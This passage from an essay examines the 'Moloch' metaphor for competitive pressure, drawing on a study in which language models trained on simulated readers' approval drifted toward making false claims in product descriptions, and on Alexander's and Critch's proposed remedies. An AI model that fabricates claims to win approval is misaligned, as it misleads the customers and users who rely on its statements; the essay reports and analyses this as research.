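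The gains in popularity seem to carry over to people. In a separate test, human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

The contest that shaped each model was between two of its own drafts. No seller could go out of business, and none adjusted its pitch because it expected a rival to lie. A monopolist could follow the same procedure by training its only sales assistant on the drafts customers liked best. The models changed because of the training signal. El and Zou chose to reward approval, which came from simulated readers who saw only the drafts. In Sober's terms, there was selection for drafts that readers liked and, in most cases, selection of false claims as a by-product.

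Competition may still explain why a company would choose such a signal, since a company that fears losing customers has more reason to train its models to please them. El and Zou assume this motive without testing it. Researchers could test it by letting companies choose how to train their models and varying the number of rivals. They could also keep the rivals and let readers check the facts. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabrications that simulated ones miss. Training a model on randomly picked drafts, as in the neutral condition of the arithmetic market, would help show how much of the change comes from further training of any kind.

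### The defence of the name

A defender of the metaphor could accept all this and still want to keep the name because it makes people pay attention. When people use the name as Alexander first explained it, they look at the incentives instead of looking for a villain. Critch reports that more than one of his peers thought of Moloch when he described his automated companies, so the name seems to help people recognize the pattern in a new setting. He also worries that researchers who think about AI catastrophes in technical terms give such processes too little attention, and "Moloch" is more likely to attract their attention than "robust agent-agnostic process".

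However, the name "Moloch" can also direct attention away from people who could act differently and whom outsiders could persuade. If Anthropic's managers dropped its pledge because they expected rivals not to match it, outsiders can question that forecast, or try to change it by getting the rivals to commit too.

The name also affects which remedies seem natural. According to Carlsmith, Alexander wants to replace Moloch with a better ruler, a "Gardener" powerful enough to protect human values everywhere. Alexander admits that central control on that scale risks producing a Stalin. Critch proposes changing the rules under which companies deal with one another, so that competitive pressure falls to a tolerable level. He doesn't say what level would be tolerable in any particular industry, or what would convince companies that the new rules were more cooperative than the old ones.
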